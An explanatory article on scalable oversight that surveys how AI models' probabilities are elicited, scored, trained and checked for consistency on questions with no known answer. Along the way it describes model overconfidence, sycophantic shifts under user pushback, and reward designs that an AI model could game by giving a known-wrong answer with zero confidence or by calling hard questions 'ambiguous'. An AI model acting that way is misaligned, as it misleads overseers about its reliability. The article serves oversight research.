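# AI oversight on questions with no known answer: eliciting, testing and combining probabilities

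## Questions with no known answer, and what makes a probability good

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker supervisor, human or AI, can supervise a stronger AI system. Developers correct AI systems largely by judging their outputs, which gets harder as the systems come to know more than the judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as training AI models well with limited human attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that might outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the proposed methods differ in how the systems interact and what information they can access. These methods remain research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks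 from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

Many of these methods produce a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a judge model might read two opposed arguments and assign a probability of 0.8 to the first conclusion. Assessing whether 0.8 was a good probability is fairly simple if the question has a ground truth, an answer that someone knows or can obtain independently of the judges. Researchers mostly test oversight methods on such questions, but overseers also need the methods for questions without a ground truth.

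### Scoring a probability when the answer comes in

When the answers are known, we can check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone. The paper pairs calibration with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, because calibration alone is easy to achieve. For example, if rain falls on 30% of July days in a city, someone who says "30%" every July morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

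A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty or a reward. For a yes/no question, let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and let *q* be the stated probability. The Brier score is (*q* − *y*)². The logarithmic score is −log *q* if the claim is true and −log(1 − *q*) if it is false. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, class both as strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating exactly the credence they hold.

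Someone who believes a claim with credence 0.7 and says 0.7 expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 0.9, they expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a person with credence *p* who states *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest only when *q* equals *p*.

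Not every natural-looking penalty works like this. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the absolute penalty |*y* − *q*| beside the other two, and under it the same person does best by pretending to be certain:

| Stated probability (true credence 0.7) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
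| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

All of these are expectations, which the forecaster can calculate privately. The actual penalty depends on the outcome *y*. Until the outcome is known, the Brier penalty for saying 0.7 could be either 0.09 or 0.49, and nobody can tell which. Replacing *y* with something else, such as another judge's verdict, makes it possible to calculate a penalty, but the forecaster's best report is then their credence that the other judge will say yes, which may be far from their credence in the claim.

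Proper scoring rules have limits even where outcomes exist. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that they reward honesty only from forecasters who care about the average penalty and are indifferent to risk. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Still, Lehmann, whose review is about schemes that do without outcomes, says one should score against the truth whenever it is available.

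### How an answer can be missing

Lehmann sorts unverifiable information by who can observe it and when. For judging AI output, sorting by what prevents verification is more useful.

Sometimes only cost does. A team of security experts could establish whether one AI-written program of 100,000 lines contains an exploitable flaw, but they could not do it for every program. This is the mildest case. A proper scoring rule stays proper when one multiplies it by a constant, and the probability of a check is such a constant, so occasional checks are enough to make honesty pay. Lehmann gives the example of ten scientific studies: experts have a reason to report honestly on whether each would replicate as long as there is a chance that someone will replicate at least one. (The reason evaporates for any study that the experts know nobody will ever pick.)

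Other answers come too late. A forecast about the year 2100 will eventually turn out true or false, but the overseer has to act now, and the forecaster may not live to be rewarded for accuracy.

An untried policy is harder, and the first of three questions that recur below is about one. Suppose a town votes down free bus travel. Would car traffic have been at least 5% lower a year later if the vote had gone the other way? The question is clear, and roadside counters would have settled it if the buses had been made free, but they weren't. Towns that did try free buses provide only indirect evidence. There may not even be a yes-or-no answer. If the traffic would have depended on a bus strike or a hard winter, perhaps the most anyone can truly say is that a drop of at least 5% had a certain chance.

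The second question is whether a given AI system counts as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a term people use loosely for a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. An observer could have a complete record of what the system can do and not know what to answer, because "about" and "most" have no exact cutoffs. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* treats ordinary vagueness like this as a special case of indeterminacy. In its example, it is indeterminate whether the word "rich" applies to certain moderately rich people, and more information about their finances would not settle it. Stipulating a threshold for AGI, such as beating 90% of professionals in forty listed occupations, replaces the original question with a different one that can be checked. Two people with different thresholds can then give opposite answers while agreeing about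 everything the system does.

The third is a personal quarrel. Two friends rent a holiday cottage together; one pulls out four days before the trip because her dog has fallen ill, and the other keeps her half of the deposit. Who was in the wrong? Some of the missing information is factual, such as what they had agreed about cancelling. But people who knew all the facts could still disagree about how much a sick dog excuses, because that depends on values. Moral philosophers dispute whether such a question has a correct answer. Some think it does, and that people can get it wrong. Others think an answer is correct only relative to a moral standard, and others that there is no fact at all. A poll would measure only how many people side with the dog owner. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tests a market-like oversight scheme on several tasks, including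 everyday dilemmas from online advice forums. But all its benchmarks reduce to two-way choices with a ground truth, and the paper leaves performance where truth is "hazy" as an open challenge.

### What doing well could mean

Weather forecasters faced an easier version of this problem. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people conflate when they praise a forecast: consistency, or honest reporting, which is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster thinks; quality, the match between forecasts and observations; and value, the benefit to whoever acts on them. Consistency is the hardest of the three for an outsider to judge. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to classify their own comparison of forecasts with observations, and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

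Psychologists who study judgement make a related distinction, which Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, takes from Kenneth Hammond. Coherence criteria test judgements against logic or another formal model, while correspondence criteria test them against events. A judge who gives 0.8 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation fails on coherence, because the two should add up to 1. Spotting this error doesn't require knowing the outcome, which makes coherence attractive where outcomes are missing.

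Oversight requires some standards that matter less in weather forecasting. A credence should stay the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. It should change in response to good arguments but not to mere persistence. Somebody with a stake in the result should not be able to push the number up with money or talk, which matters more when the judge is weaker than the system trying to persuade it. A credence should also not express more certainty than the question allows. Assigning 0.99 to the claim that a borderline system is AGI is a mistake, even though no later event will reveal it.

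Which of these standards apply depends on the question. For the free buses, a probability should still be close to a hidden truth, whether that truth is a yes or no or a chance, although no one can measure how close it is. For the AGI question as it stands, there may be no truth for the credence to be close to. The remaining standards are then mostly coherence, steadiness under rewording and restraint, plus accuracy about the parts that have answers (what the system can do, how people use the word). For the quarrel, an overseer can ask a judge to be accurate about the facts and open about the moral standard it applies. Whether the overseer can also ask for an accurate verdict depends on which of the three views of moral truth is right.

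Success on one standard is weak evidence of success on another. Imagine a machine that returns 0.5 to every yes/no question. Rewording does not shift it and nobody can manipulate it. It never claims undue certainty. A claim and its negation always add up to 1, and if the test set contains every claim together with its negation, the machine is perfectly calibrated as well. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 on every question, the same as for someone who knows nothing. (Offer it three mutually exclusive options and the coherence goes too, since it gives them 1.5 between them.)

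An incoherent judge can also be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose the incoherent judge gives a claim 0.8 and its negation 0.3, and the claim is true. That judge gets Brier penalties of 0.04 and 0.09, while a coherent judge who said 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.64 on each. Dunwoody reports that Hammond found roughly this pattern in people generally, who are often incompetent when researchers test them for coherence but well adapted when researchers test them against events. Honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since an astrologer may report exactly what she believes. So a method may pass every test that can be run without an answer key and still be far from the truth, and it takes some further argument to link passing those tests to accuracy.

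### What a stated 50% can mean

A single credence does not show how much evidence supports it, and this is easiest to see at the middle of the scale. Suppose one coin has come up heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, while another has never been tossed and may be bent to any degree in either direction. A reasonable person gives 0.5 to heads on the next toss of each. If each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, the credence for the first hardly moves, to about 0.5005. For the second, someone who started out treating every possible bias as equally likely should now say 11/12, or about 0.92. Economists and philosophers distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight, and a single credence records only the balance. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* traces this distinction to Keynes in 1921.

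One response is to replace the single number with something looser, such as a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys models that represent a person's beliefs this way. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, uses sequences of bets to argue against this. Roughly, a person with that range for a claim may feel free to refuse a bet that wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and then to refuse the reverse bet a minute later, although taking both would have made $5 for certain. The argument is about what perfect rationality requires. Even if Elga is right, an overseer who gets 0.5 from a model needs to know how much evidence supports that figure, and a single number doesn't show this.

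People also use 50% to mean that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether the answer was a good estimate or they did not know. Answers of 50% were more likely than others to come with "don't know". The "don't know" answers also tracked age and illness less closely, so they were worse as probabilities. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attributed this use of 50% to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to express general uncertainty. They found less of the effect when respondents had an explicit scale from 0 to 100. Language models may well do the same, since they learn from text that people wrote, though neither study tested that.

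When a question is ill-defined, a probability may reflect the ambiguity of a word. Half of the sensible definitions of AGI might include the system and half exclude it, and no amount of testing the system would then change the "50%". Philosophers dispute whether people's half-hearted attitude to a borderline case is a credence that obeys the laws of probability. In the quarrel, "50%" can mislead in another way, because it may mean that the two friends share the blame equally, which is a confident verdict rather than an expression of doubt.

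This blurring appears to harm the confidence scores researchers draw from language models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 triplets of related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models and scored how well each ranked good responses above bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Asking the model outright for its confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions, 0.42 when vague questions were added, and 0.26 on the questions with several acceptable answers. All 16 methods got worse in both settings. A good response to a vague question was a request for clarification, so part of the drop may reflect a change in what counted as good. However, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction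 via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that the usual measures, even combined, did not separate a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the question itself, and that a separate detector for ambiguity added information.

Models may distinguish between kinds of doubt internally better than the scores do. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal states on pairs of short prompts written to induce ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt without naming it. It then translated the differences into vocabulary. The ambiguity direction favoured "ambiguous", conflicting evidence favoured "controversial", and missing information favoured "cannot" and "unable". The paper describes this as a preliminary probe, and it used minimal prompts made for the purpose. If the result holds on messier questions,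 some of the information that a bare 50% hides could be recoverable from the model's internal states.

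## Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, usually with some randomness. These are probabilities for the next token, not credences in claims about free buses or AGI. An overseer can construct a credence from them, ask the model to state one, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. These methods can give different numbers for the same claim.

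### Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated samples

Suppose the overseer shows a model the claim that free buses would have cut traffic by at least 5%, asks whether it is true or false, and looks at the probabilities for the next token. If "True" has probability 0.56 and "False" has 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 on other words, the overseer can rescale the two to 0.7 and 0.3. "True" and "TRUE" can be separate tokens, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants.

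The result measures how likely the model is to continue the text with a particular word, which is evidence about the claim only if training has linked that word's probability to whether the claim is true. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that work from 2022 showed models could express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately, but later work found that preference training, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers, distorts the internal probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that reasons in writing before it answers typically commits to an answer while reasoning. By the time it writes the answer, the answer tokens are close to certain, however weak the reasoning was. Many companies also don't give outsiders access to token probabilities.

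Any language model can be asked to state a probability, but the number it gives is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Results from small models seem to support this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. The same paper cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's internal signals for correctness and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A model may therefore hold information about its own reliability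 that its stated number leaves out.

The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of runs that give an answer as its probability. If the model answers "true" in 14 of 20 runs, the share is 0.7. This measures how stable the answer is at a given setting of the randomness, and turning the randomness down pushes the share towards 0 or 1 without giving the model any new information. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gives that answer a share of 1. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on real personal quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who was in the wrong. For 200 of the quarrels, it sampled each model 15 times per quarrel. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever changed their verdicts. An overseer who treated those shares as credences would conclude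 that both models were almost certain who was to blame in nearly every quarrel.

### Measuring calibration with bins

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90%, of which 75 are right, which leaves a gap of 15 points. It gives another 100 answers at 60%, of which 65 are right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

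ECE = (100/200) × 0.15 + (100/200) × 0.05 = 0.10.

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and its average confidence (75%) exceeds its accuracy (70%) by only 5 points. Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, if 45 of 50 answers at 82% confidence are right, and 40 of 50 at 88% are right, both groups are off by 8 points and the more confident answers are right less often. But if a single bin covers 80% to 90%, its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its gap is zero.

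ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score partly because it needs no bins. It has a drawback of its own, which is that it mixes calibration with knowledge. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated and gets a penalty of 0.21. One that is right 95% of the time and always says 85% is underconfident by 10 points, but its penalty is only about 0.06.

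### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. In ordinary training for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a lucky guess pays as well as knowledge. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

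*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic score can create the same incentive even with the correctness reward included, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

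The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The model's ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1% respectively). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

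Here the stated number estimates the chance that the marking procedure will accept the answer. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference text exactly, so the model's confidence also has to account for the risk that a correct answer is worded differently from the reference answer. If human markers decided who was at fault in the cottage quarrel, the same training would teach the model to predict the markers' verdicts.

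### How well calibrated current models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. One of the six question sets, LifeEval, scores confidence against a known probability instead of a single outcome. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, then states the chance that its guess is within, say, five years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct chance. Models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, and chat models 0.150. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34%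 confidence, but the true chance was about 10%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

Questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are harder. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and gave six models only the question text, with no search. On the questions that resolved after the Claude models' training data ended, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving the overall frequency of "yes" as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions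 did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The study did not compare the models with the market's own prices.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found much worse calibration on KalshiBench, a set of 300 resolved questions from the US market Kalshi. The ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The study's tables suggest another explanation. The prompt asked for an answer and then for the confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times, yet it gave a confidence above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. It had probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, making it overconfident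 by 15 points instead of 40. Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude mostly followed the instruction. The ranking may therefore reflect how the models read one sentence of the prompt more than it reflects their calibration.

Systems built for forecasting do better. ForecastBench is a running benchmark of questions about future events, and entrants may search the web and combine several models. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, those people last gave forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that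 the comparison is extrapolated across different questions. Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, points out that entrants receive the current market price on market questions. By Dominus's count in August 2026, no entrant had demonstrably beaten that price. A separate test, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), also found that none of four models beat the betting market's Brier score over 104 matches. Questions about a policy that a town voted down have no such price to start from.

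### Carrying calibration over to questions without answers

Training a model to be calibrated requires questions with known answers. *Position* (2026) notes that other ways of training models to be consistent with themselves don't have this requirement. An overseer who relies on a model's probability of 0.7 about the free buses assumes that what the model learned from questions with known answers still applies.

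One reason to trust this is that a calibrated model has to detect thin evidence, a shaky step in an argument or a vague memory, and these warning signs don't depend on whether anyone has the answer. A question about traffic in a town that introduced free buses also looks much like one about a town that didn't, so the model may be unable to tell from the wording which one can be checked.

One objection is that a model can earn the same reward with a cruder rule. It may learn that it gets about 40% of questions about obscure dates right, and then state 40% for every such question. This rule can be perfectly calibrated in training but useless elsewhere, and on questions with no answer key, no feedback would reveal the failure. A further objection applies to the AGI question and the quarrel, where "the chance that my answer is right" may not refer to anything.

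So it matters a lot whether training teaches a model to detect its own uncertainty or to recognise types of question. Testing a trained model on a different type of checkable question gives some evidence. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other question sets. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

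| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other sets | Right above wrong, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The last column matters because an overconfident model can cut its ECE just by lowering all the probabilities it gives. The rise to 0.68 shows that some ability to tell good answers from bad ones carried over. But an ECE of 0.21 is seven times the error on the training task, and the paper describes the remaining error as often high. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, most of which it got wrong. The paper takes this as proof that calibration is a skill separate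 from knowledge, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one model and one new subject.

Other attempts at transfer failed or worked only between similar tasks. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on correctness labels lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained confidence estimators on models' internal states, and these transferred inconsistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Even within mathematics, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction fitted on GSM8K, a set of school problems, helped on the harder GSMHard, while one fitted on GSMHard generally did harm on GSM8K. Training on several datasets may help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained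 a calibrator on seven datasets together and reached an ECE of 0.118 on a new set of assistant tasks, against 0.142 for the best calibrator trained directly on those tasks. It also found that transfer works best between tasks that require similar thinking.

All these experiments need known answers to score against. The closest to a test on unanswerable questions may be ConfidenceBench's category of questions about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the better models tended to give their answers a probability of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right far more often than that. The models had, or could infer, information that their stated probabilities didn't reflect. People seem to use "fifty-fifty" in a similar way.

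On this evidence, I would give some weight to the model's probability on the free-bus question, particularly if the model has done well on towns where the policy went ahead. For the other two questions, calibration training does little except improve the model's estimates of the facts involved.

### How easily the numbers move

Without an answer key, an overseer can at least check whether a model's answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on models' verdicts about who was at fault in 2,939 quarrels described on a forum. Small edits, such as a different location or an added irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation from asking the models the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable when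 a model had originally found nobody at fault.

Changing the prompt format had the largest effect. The paper tested three formats: requesting the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, and giving the story with no instructions. The verdict was the same under all three in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, and two people doing the same job agreed on only 66%. But even under the two formats with explicit instructions, the verdicts matched in just 67.6% of cases. The paper also cites earlier work in which giving a model a persona changed or reversed its moral judgements.

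A model's verdict may change when its credence moves only slightly, for example from 0.51 to 0.49. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) directly examined the probabilities stated by GPT-4o and a Claude model. These shifted substantially depending on whether the models first estimated how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis or first gave their overall probabilities. People's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people.

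Pressure from a user is harder to interpret, because another person's opinion is sometimes evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated pressure from evidence by asking for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the probability moves more for the user's opinion than for the third party's, the difference comes from who holds the opinion. They found robust evidence of this difference across tasks that included moral and cultural judgements. Models also seem easier to sway when they are less certain. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B abandoned about 10% of its answers to economics questions under pushback when it had been certain, and nearly all of them when it had been about evenly split between four options. Those questions had correct answers. If the pattern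 also holds for borderline cases of AGI, users have the most influence on questions where there is no answer key to correct the result.

A model can give steady answers without judging well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took a story about someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves and changed it so that the person pays them off before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. Training can also make a model steadier without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model was trained on moral argument, and the share of its verdicts that flipped when the options were swapped fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. The trained model still sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and it accepted the user's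 framing more often.

### A range, or no settled answer

A number such as 0.63 suggests more precision than these experiments support. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that vague wording can be an advantage where precise probabilities are unavailable. A model could also give a range, which is more precise than vague wording but less precise than a single number. For the free buses, it might state 0.4 to 0.8. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) formally describes a range as a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that the forecaster considers plausible.

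Probability ranges are hard to reward, even when the outcome is known. If the overseer scores the point in the range closest to the outcome, the range from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. If the overseer scores the point furthest away, narrowing the range never lowers the score, so the model may as well state a single number. A range that spans 0.6 also doesn't settle a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 0.6. A range seems most useful alongside a best estimate, as a record of how much the estimate varied across rewordings and repeated runs. But a narrow range shows only that the estimate is stable, and a stable estimate can still rest on poor evidence.

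For the AGI question, a range would not show whether the model lacks knowledge or the term is vague. Separate credences would be more informative, say 0.95 if AGI means matching a typical office worker on a fixed list of tasks and 0.1 if it means learning any new job unaided. The model should also be able to report that the question as worded has no settled answer. *CLASH* (2025) does something similar by offering "Ambiguous" beside "Yes" and "No" on moral dilemmas. A model could easily use this option to avoid hard questions, so an overseer would have to mix in questions that do have answers and count how often the model calls them ambiguous.

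In the cottage quarrel, the model could likewise give a probability for each disputed fact and a verdict under each moral standard it considers. If the verdict is the same under most reasonable standards, the overseer can act on it without a probability that the dog owner was in the wrong.

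## Checking probabilities without an answer key

An overseer without the answers can still compare a model's probabilities with one another. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to the claim that free buses would have cut a town's traffic by at least 5%, and in a separate conversation gives 0.45 to the claim that they would not have. If it treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the first claim is true, and $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if the second is. The two tickets together cost $1.15 and are worth exactly $1, so the model loses $0.15 whichever claim is true. If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets from the model.

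Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In works published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. The argument works even if nobody places or settles the bets, so it also applies to credences about a policy that was never tried.

### Sure losses on linked claims

Conditional and compound claims can produce sure losses too. Suppose the town has not voted yet, and the model gives 0.5 to the vote passing, 0.6 to traffic falling if it passes, and 0.4 to both happening. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A bookmaker can profit from the error with three trades, including a conditional bet that refunds the buyer's stake if the vote fails.

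| Bookmaker's trade | Vote fails | Passes, traffic falls | Passes, traffic doesn't fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the model a $1 bet on both events for $0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Buys a $1 conditional bet on traffic falling for $0.60 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Buys a bet that pays $0.60 if the vote passes for $0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A sure loss proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one. Correcting the inconsistency also improves accuracy very little. Lowering the earlier credences of 0.70 and 0.45 by the same amount until they add up to 1 gives 0.625 and 0.375. If the first claim is true, the sum of the two Brier penalties falls from 0.293 to 0.281. If it is false, the sum falls from 0.793 to 0.781. The correction therefore lowers the total penalty by only about 0.01 in either case, whereas leaning toward the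 wrong answer raises it by 0.50.

### Consistency checks on forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test from these ideas. Models rarely give exactly the same number twice, so the researchers wanted a measure that grows smoothly with the size of the inconsistency. Their main one is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, with payments that follow a logarithmic scoring rule. If the model gives a claim probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the measure is

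−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. For 0.70 and 0.45 it is 0.024. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is off by 0.10, the same as for the first pair, but the score is 0.057 because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1. A second measure counts how many standard deviations the answers are from those of a forecaster who draws many possible worlds at random and reports how often each event happens.

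The team used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Another model combined the questions into linked sets, such as a claim with its negation, or two claims with their conjunction. The forecasters were eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without written reasoning. They answered each question separately. Because the outcomes were known, the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for the profit measure on seven of the checks and on all ten together. A positive number means the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

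| Check | What should hold | Forecasting sites | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | A claim is no more probable than what follows from it | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "Both" stays within the limits set by each claim | 0.68 | 0.54 |
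| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions, plausibly because they are harder to pass without accounting for how events depend on each other. The machine from the earlier example, which always answers 0.5, passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

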